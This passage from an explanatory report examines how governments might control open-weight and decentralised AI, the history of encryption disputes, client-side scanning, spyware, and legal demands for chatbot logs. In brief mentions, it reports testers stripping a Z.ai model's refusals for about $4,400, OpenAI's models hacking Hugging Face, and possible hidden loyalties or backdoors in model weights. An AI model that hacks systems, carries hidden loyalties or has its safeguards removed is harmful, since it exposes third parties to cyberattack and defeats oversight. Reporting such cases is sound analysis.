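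Governments have strong control over the supply of hardware. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that America and its allies still control the chipmaking equipment, chips and cloud computing that China needs. A government could also limit who buys or rents chips like the B200, and a volunteer network such as Covenant AI's would then struggle to find participants. The government would find it much harder to control the gaming cards already in people's homes.

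Cloud companies matter most for the largest open models, because few people can run these themselves. If a government barred hosts from offering K3, nearly every individual user would lose access, and police would not have to search anyone's home. The journalist could look for a host abroad, but her government could block the host's website or stop banks from processing payments to it. Payments are also a weakness of training networks. Covenant AI rewarded its contributors, and people who train for money need an exchange or a bank to convert their rewards into ordinary currency.

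Download sites and app stores offer weaker control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. If Hugging Face had to remove a model, copies would probably circulate elsewhere, as copies of LLaMA did. If app stores had to remove the programs that run models, people who rely on phones would be affected more than people with laptops, who can usually install software from any website.

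A government can also decide which models its agencies and contractors use, or make it a crime to possess a model. A procurement rule is easy to enforce because companies that want government contracts have a reason to comply. A ban on possession would be hard to enforce, but it is the only one of these measures that directly applies to a model on an offline laptop.

### American proposals on Chinese models

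In July 2026 US officials discussed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The ban would have been hard to enforce because nobody has a list of the users. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation that shows how difficult it would be to compile one.

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the United States, to help handle about 80,000 customer conversations a day. The delivery company DoorDash has made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so sales records would not have revealed that they were using the models. Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on one from Moonshot, and the public found out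 only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. If using such models had been banned, a programmer using Cursor could have broken the law without knowing it.

In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They point out that a model is harder to trace than equipment because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The comparison is less convincing on how hard the models are to remove. DoorDash said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses to another model almost immediately.

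The chairmen's more urgent concern is hacking. The newest open-weight model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Testers reduced its refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American companies may sell to it but doesn't stop people from downloading the models it releases.

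The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists other proposals, including an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would disclose what a product contains. None of these would remove Qwen from a private person's laptop. The disclosure rules might even help the journalist find out which model was behind a service she used. They would also give a later government much of the information it needed to enforce a wider ban against companies.

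Congress has considered both milder and harsher measures. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). A House bill reported in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). This power would work on hosted models but not downloaded ones, unless chips had a built-in switch like the one Buterin has suggested.

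### China's controls on its own developers

China's government can restrict the same models before anyone downloads them. In July 2026, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed less restrictive rules in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). They would put 23 AI technologies under export control, including some used in large models and agents, but would exempt technology that developers had already published. The ministry invited comments until 15 November, but it required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement until the final rules take effect.

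A commerce ministry spokesperson said that China wanted to encourage open-source AI. Developers releasing technology openly would get licences automatically, more or less on filing, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). But the draft export catalogue would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. A strong general model may be able to do both, so officials could have grounds for holding one back. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration process for open release.

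Under the draft, foreigners could still use hosted Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but putting a controlled model on servers abroad would count as an export. In June the US government had done almost the opposite by cutting foreigners off from two hosted models. China's approach favours hosted access, which is the less private option for a foreign journalist.

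Even if automatic licensing turns out to be a formality, it gives officials a record of coming releases and a procedure they could tighten later. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If China stopped approving releases and American companies stopped publishing open models, new ones would have to come from developers in other countries or from decentralised networks.

### What oversight would be lost

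Many proposals for regulating AI rely on frontier training's need for enormous data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes these as an attractive means of government control because they are easy to detect and only a few organisations own them. A government can find out who is training a powerful model, ask for tests before release and hold somebody responsible if it causes harm. If thousands of people in dozens of countries trained a model together, there might be nobody to test or withdraw it, and nobody to take to court.

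Little would be lost at today's scale, because Covenant-72B offers criminals nothing that better open-weight models do not already offer. The loss would become serious if networks came close to the frontier, or if governments stopped companies from publishing dangerous models and a network could then train an equivalent. Epoch AI points out that such networks limit which models a government can regulate through data centres. Buterin's emergency brake has the same problem. It would cover only industrial hardware, and Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on consumer graphics cards. If that method worked at a much larger scale, volunteers could keep training models while the data centres were idle.

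Decentralised training could improve some forms of oversight. Covenant AI published versions of its model from different stages of training, and participants could see where every site stored its changes. Outside researchers can use such material to look for when a model picked up a suspicious behaviour. Commercial developers rarely publish anything similar, so a hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought fears might be easier to find in an open network, if somebody examined the records.

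The same methods can also help the largest companies and governments. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a single run that would get enough electricity by using about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, with 10 gigawatts in all. One company could own every site. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that spreading a run over several counties or states eases the strain on local power supplies. A government could do the same to make a secret project less conspicuous, and foreign inspectors looking for one huge data centre might miss it. Its citizens would be no better protected, because the government would still control every site.

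## Encrypted messaging and government access

Governments have tried to gain access to encrypted communications since the early 1990s, so encryption has a much longer record as protection against the state than open-weight models or decentralised training. It has largely worked as intended, in that a company carrying a properly encrypted message cannot read it even if a court orders it to. Police and intelligence agencies have responded by targeting backups, phones and records of who contacts whom, and by pressing companies to redesign their services.

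### How two phones agree on a key

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a secret key while somebody listens to everything they send. Suppose the journalist's phone and her source's phone both start from the numbers 5 and 23, which anyone may know. Her phone picks a secret number, 7, works out 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. His phone picks 3, works out 5³ = 125 and sends the remainder, 10. Her phone then raises his 10 to the power 7, and his phone raises her 17 to the power 3. When they divide by 23, both get the remainder 14, because each has in effect calculated 5²¹.

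The carrier has seen 5, 23, 17 and 10, but needs one of the secret powers to get 14. Anyone could find a secret power by trial and error with numbers this small, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find one in a useful time. Signal and WhatsApp use a related method and keep replacing the key, so someone who steals today's key cannot use it to read last month's messages.

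Each phone also has to identify whose number it has received, and normally relies on the company's server for this. Whoever controls the server could send each phone a number of their own, agree a separate key with each, and read everything passing between them. In 2018 two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed something similar, in which a provider would silently add the police to a chat as an extra participant. The encryption would still work, but the police would hold a key.

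Users can check for false keys by comparing a code shown on both phones, though few do. *DKVE* (2026) describes an automatic check that draws on a user's contacts. In tests, the check kept false alarms below 0.1 per cent and missed fewer than 1 per cent of attacks. But on data from one social network it succeeded 52.3 per cent of the time, because users had on average only three contacts who could help.

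### What encryption leaves exposed

When a federal grand jury in California demanded a user's records from Signal in 2021, Signal could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected. This was the result of both encryption and Signal's decision not to keep records of who wrote to whom.

WhatsApp encrypts messages in much the same way but can give the police more data. In 2018 American investigators suspected Natalie Edwards, a Treasury official, of leaking bank reports to a BuzzFeed journalist. They could not read her WhatsApp messages, but they used a court order to get a record of when she sent them and to whom. The record showed that she and the reporter exchanged about 70 messages in roughly 20 minutes after midnight. Edwards pleaded guilty and received six months in prison. Investigators had other evidence, but the pattern of messages helped them connect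 her to the reporter.

Backups on either the sender's or the recipient's side can also expose encrypted messages, because a phone may store copies in a cloud account that the provider can open. Anyone who can unlock either phone can read the conversation too, and an AI assistant inside the app may send parts of it elsewhere.

If messages are not end-to-end encrypted, police can ask the messaging company for them. In June 2022 police in Nebraska served a warrant on Meta for Facebook messages between Jessica Burgess and her 17-year-old daughter, Celeste. In the messages, the two discussed pills to end Celeste's pregnancy, which was past the state's 20-week limit. Both women pleaded guilty to charges arising from the case, and Jessica was sentenced to two years in prison. Meta made end-to-end encryption the default for personal Messenger chats in December 2023. If it had done so earlier, the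 police would have needed one of the women's phones, or a backup, to get the messages.

### The Clipper chip and the San Bernardino phone

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of each chip's key, and police with a warrant could combine the halves and listen. The next year the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that a user could keep the encryption and disable the police access. The chip checked its access data with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try fake data until some passed.

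The government eventually gave up on Clipper. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues recall in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that police had predicted they would "go dark" without such access. Instead, the internet gave police far more data than before, including location records and stored email.

The dispute returned after a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone but not its passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that removed this limit. At 80 milliseconds a guess, a computer could then have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 14 minutes. Apple refused, arguing that the software could be adapted for other iPhones. The FBI dropped the case in March after paying an outside firm to unlock the phone, and the courts never settled whether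 Apple had to obey.

### What police lose

The British government argues for access by comparing it to older search powers. Its spokesperson told Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". On this view, elected governments and judges should decide what the police may see, and a technology company should not be able to overrule them by changing its product.

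Encrypted messages can contain valuable evidence. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, a phone service popular with organised criminals, and copied its users' messages. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, the operation led to more than 6,500 arrests and the seizure of nearly €900 million. Supporters of access can point to the crimes that police would otherwise have missed, while opponents can respond that the police succeeded without a law requiring every messaging service to build in access.

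Child-protection bodies also argue that many police inquiries begin when a company spots an abuse image and reports it, so if the company cannot see the image, there may be no suspect to investigate. When Facebook stopped scanning European messages in December 2020 because of a change in privacy law, reports relating to the EU fell by 58 per cent in 18 weeks, according to America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). One offender can generate many reports, and some reports are mistaken, so this does not mean that police cases fell by the same amount, but police did lose many leads. Europol's director warned of the same danger in March 2026, when the EU's scanning rules were about to lapse (Agence Europe, *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*).

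Encryption has become a bigger obstacle to American wiretaps. The federal courts' annual reports recorded four wiretaps in 2012 that investigators could not decipher. In 2020 investigators met encryption in 398 of 2,377 authorised wiretaps and could not read the messages in 383, or about one in six of all those authorised. The figure probably understates the problem, since police have little reason to request a wiretap they expect to be useless. Police have also sometimes overstated the problem. The FBI claimed that it had been locked out of nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

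### The security argument and Salt Typhoon

Abelson and colleagues object that a provider cannot build access that only honest police can use. If a provider keeps keys that open everyone's messages, spies and criminals will try to steal them. Keeping old keys also undoes the protection that Signal gets from constantly replacing them. A provider that operates in many countries would have to decide which governments could use the access, and governments that jail journalists can issue court orders as easily as other governments can. Abelson and colleagues asked governments for a concrete technical design that engineers could examine, rather than a general demand for access.

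Telephone networks provide a test of government access because many countries require carriers to build in a means of wiretapping. In 2004 and 2005 intruders took over the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and used them to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Investigators found no sign that the intruders needed help from a court or the police.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies in a campaign that became public in 2024. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that the hackers stole large numbers of call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers also copied information about people whom American authorities were monitoring under court orders. A foreign intelligence service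 could use that information to learn which of its spies the FBI had discovered.

This supports the warning that access systems attract attackers, but less conclusively than the Greek case does. Public evidence does not show that Salt Typhoon used the wiretapping equipment to listen to calls, and the companies could have lost customers' call records even if that equipment had not existed. The calls and texts were exposed because the carriers could access their contents. End-to-end encryption would have protected those contents, but not the call records. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, although the FBI had spent years asking companies to make such messages readable to police.

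### Britain's order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data, including backups, on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot open these backups even when served with a warrant. In early 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order requiring a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. Schneier (2026) explains in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* that such notices are issued under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users.

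For almost two years the UK government refused to confirm that the Apple technical capability notice existed. Three Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges ended that secrecy on 19 November 2026 in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). They found the government had not shown that confirming the notice would harm national security, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

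The tribunal did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and the notice's contents remain secret. A hearing on its legality should take place in the first half of 2027. The government says it never gets direct access to a company's systems, and that the notice only requires Apple to preserve an ability it already had. Getting a particular person's data would still require separate legal authority.

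The order shows how much a government can achieve without breaking any encryption. Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing a product, and British customers lost protection they had chosen. People in other countries could still turn it on in late November 2026. But if the Norwegian journalist uses it and her source in London does not, British police may be able to get their conversation from his backup. If he knew of this risk, he could avoid it by turning off cloud backups and encrypting the files he wants to keep with his own software, which an order to Apple would not cover.

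### The EU's unfinished rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted chats. Opponents call the plan "Chat Control". EU institutions are still negotiating it, and interim rules let companies scan voluntarily. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo do so (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).

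The previous interim rules lapsed on 3 April 2026, and new ones, adopted in July, run until 3 April 2028. In the European Parliament, 314 members voted to reject the new rules and 276 to keep them, but rejection needed 360 votes. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) shows that Parliament added an exemption for messages "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to cover a message that a phone is about to encrypt, which would keep client-side scanning outside the rules too. France accepted the text so that reports could resume, but objected in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) that the exemption was very broad.

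The permanent law could be less protective. By late November negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). But a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council's negotiations, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary scanning rules. The German Bar Association warns that this could open the way to client-side scanning. Parliament wants scanning to target particular users with a judge's approval, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the interim rules and their exemption stay in force.

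The Commission is also looking for ways to give police access to encrypted data more generally. It has asked experts for a "technology roadmap" and wants better decryption tools for Europol, but according to Inside Privacy it has not announced a law to break encryption. France expected the experts' conclusions in November. In 2025 CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team, complained that officials were hoping for "a magic bullet" rather than presenting a solution. Abelson and colleagues had made much the same complaint ten years earlier.

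Other governments already have wider powers. China's counter-terrorism law requires telecom and internet companies to help with decryption. India can order large messaging services to identify the first person who sent a message, but not to reveal what it said. Indian law limits these orders to serious offences, but that category includes offences against national security and public order. If the authorities had a copy of a document leaked to a journalist and could treat the leak as such an offence, they might use the rule to look for the source.

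### Scanning on the phone

Client-side scanning gets around encryption by checking images on the phone. To find known illegal images, software turns each picture into a short fingerprint and compares it with a list of theirs. Finding new ones requires a model to judge what the picture shows. Supporters say that matching known images reveals nothing about the rest of a person's photographs, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection body, describes the technology as effective and privacy-preserving.

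Suppose a service carries a billion images a day and one in a million is illegal, which makes 1,000 illegal images. A scanner that detects 90 per cent of them finds 900 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent images, it raises about a million false alarms. Only one alert in about 1,100 is correct. Keeping everything else the same, the results depend heavily on the false-alarm rate:

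| Innocent images wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 20 million | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 99.9% |

If one day's alerts included a million false alarms and each took a reviewer ten seconds to check, checking them would take about 2,800 hours. Reviewers would also see a million private pictures that should never have left people's phones.

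No one can yet build a reliable system that detects new child sexual abuse images or grooming with error rates below a few per cent, according to *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), which 594 scientists had signed by 1 December. Matching known images can be far more accurate. A service can reduce accidental errors further by waiting for several matches from the same account before flagging it. Apple, which proposed such a system in 2021, planned to wait for about 30 matches and estimated that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year.

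Apple's estimate covered accidental false matches, but people can also cause them on purpose. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel created different images with matching fingerprints in both Apple's system and Microsoft's widely used PhotoDNA. An attacker could send someone a series of harmless-looking pictures that the scanner would report as abuse. Human reviewers might clear the victim, but only after examining the pictures. Apple abandoned its plan after strong criticism.

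Even a perfectly accurate scanner would be dangerous if a government controlled its list of fingerprints. A fingerprint does not reveal what content it matches, so officials could add one for a protest poster or a page of a leaked document and learn which phones held a copy. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and others, 2021) makes this argument and describes client-side scanning as bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Apple had proposed using only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. That would make it harder for one government to add its own, but a government could pass a law requiring a different list.

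### Spyware

A state that cannot read messages in transit can break into a phone and read them there. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can infect some phones without the owner tapping anything, then copy messages and switch on the microphone. WhatsApp found that attackers had used its service to target about 1,400 devices with Pegasus in 2019. In January 2025 it warned roughly 90 more people, including journalists, that they had been targeted with spyware from Paragon, another Israeli company.

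Encryption, like a local model, gives limited protection to someone a government has already singled out, but it makes mass surveillance expensive. In 2016 The New York Times reported that NSO charged $650,000 to spy on ten phones, plus a $500,000 installation fee. At $65,000 a phone, monitoring a million people would have cost $65 billion. Such wide use would also have made the spyware much easier for researchers to discover and block.

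AI could reduce the cost of hacking phones. Epoch AI's $1,000 Firefox attacks were not complete phone spyware, which usually has to get through several layers of protection. But if the price of finding flaws keeps falling and companies can't repair them quickly enough, governments will be able to afford to attack many more people.

### Reading everything else

AI has already made reading unencrypted messages much cheaper. At the hosted price one r/LocalLLaMA member calculated, processing 160 million messages of 50 tokens each would cost $400. A person who spent five seconds on each message would need about 110 years of full-time work. The model would make mistakes, but a security service could use it to pick out a few thousand messages for officers to read.

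A language model can search for anyone who seems to be planning a strike, helping a reporter or losing faith in the president, even if their messages contain none of the words a keyword search would look for. The Nebraska police had a suspect before they asked Meta for messages, but a government with access to everyone's unencrypted messages could use a model to find suspects.

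## Keeping conversations with an AI private from the state

When a journalist pastes a leaked document into a chatbot's website, encryption protects the text only on its way to the company's servers, which have to decrypt it so the model can process it. A government can then order the company to hand over whatever it keeps.

In November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that someone watching the network could often use the size and timing of encrypted packets to tell whether a conversation with an AI was about a chosen topic. Several providers responded by adding random padding to their models' answers.

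### What courts and police have demanded

The largest known demand for AI conversations came from newspapers, not a government. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how often ChatGPT repeated their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. Law360 reports that District Judge Sidney Stein refused in June to lift the order, although OpenAI objected that it harmed users' privacy. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

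Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which the company had sampled at random. The sample left out business, education and API customers (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025)). In its objection, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers conceded that more than 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with their claims. On that figure, fewer than 2,000 were relevant. OpenAI offered to find and produce only those, but Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026 (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs as well (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

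OpenAI removed identifying details from the 20 million chats, and court orders restrict what the publishers may do with them. Removing names works less well for conversations than for most records, because a reporter who pastes in her draft may identify herself and her source in the text. The police received no chats in this case, but it showed that a judge can order a company to keep chats it had promised to delete.

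The first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT data became public in October 2025. According to Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, an undercover Homeland Security agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who described some of his ChatGPT prompts and the answers. Investigators used those prompts to ask OpenAI to identify him. Gizmodo noted that the prompts seemed to be unrelated to the alleged crimes and served only to identify the account.

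Riana Pfefferkorn of the same centre points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that entered a particular prompt. She calls an order for such a list a reverse prompt warrant. A government hunting for a leaker could ask for everyone who had pasted in a sentence from the leaked document, and would find the journalist without having suspected her. OpenAI's policy requires a demand to identify the accounts it concerns, but nobody knows how firmly the company would hold to this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wants AI companies to commit to resisting bulk demands.

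Figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that police have so far asked for chats one suspect at a time. The figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, its successor for late 2025, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*.

| Company and period | Requests for chats or files | Requests for account details | Emergency requests |
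|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI for user content rose elevenfold in 18 months, from a very low base. In the second half of 2025, the company handed over content from 84 accounts, or roughly one for every ten million of ChatGPT's approximately 800 million weekly users. These counts exclude national security orders, which American companies may report only in broad ranges. For the same six months, OpenAI reported 0 to 249 such orders, affecting 0 to 249 accounts.

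Governments also request account details, and a name and a payment record can be enough to identify an anonymous critic. American immigration authorities often seek these details with administrative subpoenas, which they can issue without a judge. EFF reports that the authorities have had to withdraw some of these subpoenas after users went to court or companies objected.

### Warrants and a privilege for AI chats

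Pfefferkorn argues that American law already requires police to get a warrant for chats. The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of electronic communications, and for more than 20 years courts have accepted that what a person types into a website can count as such contents, even if only a computer receives it. The agent who wanted the ChatGPT records cited this statute in his application, though Pfefferkorn admits he may have reused a template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before releasing content, whereas xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas, which are easier to get.

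According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it was still unclear in spring 2026 whether the US Constitution protects chats. Courts had long held that people lose much of their constitutional privacy protection for information they give to a company. On 29 June the Supreme Court weakened that rule in *Chatrie*, holding by six votes to three that getting a user's location history from Google is a search. Police in that case had asked Google for every phone near a bank robbery. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (UNC School of Government, 2026) suggests that the reasoning could extend to people's search terms. But the Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, so it did not settle whether police may search everyone's records to find one suspect.

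Google had by then protected its own users from warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene by moving their location histories onto their phones. Pfefferkorn writes that before this change left Google unable to comply, such warrants had grown to more than a quarter of all the American warrants it received.

The Norwegian journalist has different protections. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area, which includes Norway, through an Irish company under Irish law. American authorities can demand data that an American company controls abroad, so a court might have to decide whether OpenAI controls the data its Irish subsidiary holds. American intelligence law also protects foreigners abroad much less than it protects Americans.

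Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege" because people confide in chatbots as they do in doctors and lawyers. Courts normally cannot make a lawyer reveal what a client said in confidence, but they can order the disclosure of chats, as in the case of Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was under investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

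In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that no privilege covered Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass data to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers told him, he had given up the privilege on that too. With a local model, Heppner could have argued that he had told no third party anything, but the model would not have been a lawyer either, and the agents who searched his house would still have found the documents.

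Arizona legislators have considered a narrow version of Altman's idea. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would make a conversation with an AI privileged if the same conversation with a human professional would be. Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, told News From The States that people get good medical or legal advice only if they can admit what they have done wrong. The bill would do little for the journalist who has a model summarise a leak, because she isn't seeking that sort of advice.

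Critics answer that privileges protect relationships with professionals who owe duties to their clients and can lose their licences. *AI Privilege* (International Center for Law & Economics) also finds it hard to justify hiding chats from a court while the company that stores them may use them for training or advertising. People might run incriminating papers through a chatbot to make them privileged. OpenAI would gain from a privilege, since it is fighting demands for its users' logs and earns more when people confide in its products. A privilege would not stop an intelligence agency from stealing the logs. The International Center for Law & Economics considers technical design more promising, because a court generally can't make a provider produce data that the provider can't read.

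### Servers that their owner cannot read

If the journalist's computer can run a good enough model locally, there is no provider to serve with a warrant. She then has to trust her computer and her ability to set it up. In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported that strangers could reach about 175,000 computers running the local-model program Ollama over the internet.

Confidential computing is meant to provide some of the same privacy on a server, through a process called remote attestation. The server's chip contains a secret signing key from its manufacturer. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it, together with a new encryption key whose secret half never leaves the protected memory. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public list. If both checks pass, the phone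 encrypts the request so that only that server, running that software, can open it.

Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Its servers are meant to delete each request after answering it, and Apple's administrators have no tool for looking inside them. An outside company relays the requests, which hides the user's internet address. Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can look for flaws. WhatsApp introduced a similar system, Private Processing, in 2025 to summarise unread messages and suggest replies.

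The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the published software and the app that does the checking. In Apple's system, one company supplies all of these. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source alternative that runs on Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 chips, which any hosting company can buy. It lets users verify the different makers' hardware separately and keeps a tamper-proof log of the software. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that such protection slowed typical language-model requests on the H100 by less than 7 per cent.

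Remote attestation makes secret orders harder to carry out. If a government told Apple to record one person's requests, Apple would have to load different software onto a server, and phones would not use that server unless Apple added the software to the public list, where researchers could see it. A government could get round this by making Apple change the iPhone's software. It could also force Apple to withdraw the service, as Britain did with encrypted backups, though users would notice the withdrawal.

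The hardware has proved weaker than this reasoning assumes. In 2025 several academic teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat the protection in widely used Intel and AMD processors with fairly cheap equipment. In some cases they could forge the proof that the phone relies on. Both manufacturers say their designs are not meant to stop attackers who can physically tamper with the machine. That limit is reasonable for a bank worried about remote hackers, but police can use a court order to get physical access to servers in a data centre. Apple tries to limit the damage by preventing anyone from steering a chosen person's requests to a particular server, so a government would have to tamper with many servers to be confident of intercepting them.

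### Checking a private server with published weights

Attestation proves which files a server has loaded, but this helps only if outsiders know what the files contain. If the model is closed, users can confirm only that its file hasn't changed. If the weights are public, anyone can compare the published file's fingerprint with the server's and test their own copy of the model for censorship or other unwanted behaviour, though they could still miss a well-hidden backdoor.

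Publishing a model's weights matters less for keeping a user's question secret than publishing the code that runs the model. Weights are numbers and cannot send the question anywhere by themselves, so any leak would come from the code. Apple can therefore offer privacy with a closed model. But the weights determine the answer, so a journalist asking about Tiananmen needs assurance about the weights too.

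Combining open weights with protected hardware would help most with models like Kimi K3, which are too large to run on a laptop. Any company could load the published weights onto protected servers. The journalist could then choose a host in a country she trusted, check what it was running, and use a strong model without the host seeing her document. Confer, the chatbot from Signal's founder, already runs open-weight models in protected hardware. She would still depend on the host to stay in business and resist an order to shut down, and her payments might show that she was a customer.

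### Computing on encrypted data

A server could in principle work on a question without decrypting it. Suppose the journalist wants a stranger to add 12 and 30 without learning either number. She secretly adds 500 to the first and 800 to the second, and sends 512 and 830. The stranger returns 1,342, and she subtracts 1,300 to get 42. Homomorphic encryption extends this to multiplication, and so to everything a language model computes, which means she could use a model while trusting only the mathematics and her own device.

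Running a model on encrypted text is slow, because a model does billions of multiplications for each token and each one takes far more computation when encrypted. In *THOR* (2024), Jungho Moon and colleagues ran BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on 128 encrypted tokens in ten minutes with one graphics chip. Without encryption, the same chip would need a few thousandths of a second, so encryption made the work roughly 100,000 times slower.

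A related method splits each number into random pieces and gives them to separate servers, none of which can read the whole. It is faster, but the user has to trust the servers' owners not to combine the pieces, which a government might order them to do if the servers were all in its territory. Ye Dong and colleagues reported in *PUMA* (2023) that a model with 7 billion parameters, run this way on three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token. At that rate a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours. Later methods are faster, but Apple, WhatsApp and Confer all chose protected hardware for their chatbots and assistants. Apple does use homomorphic encryption for narrow jobs, such as recognising a landmark in a photograph.

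### Assistants that read private messages

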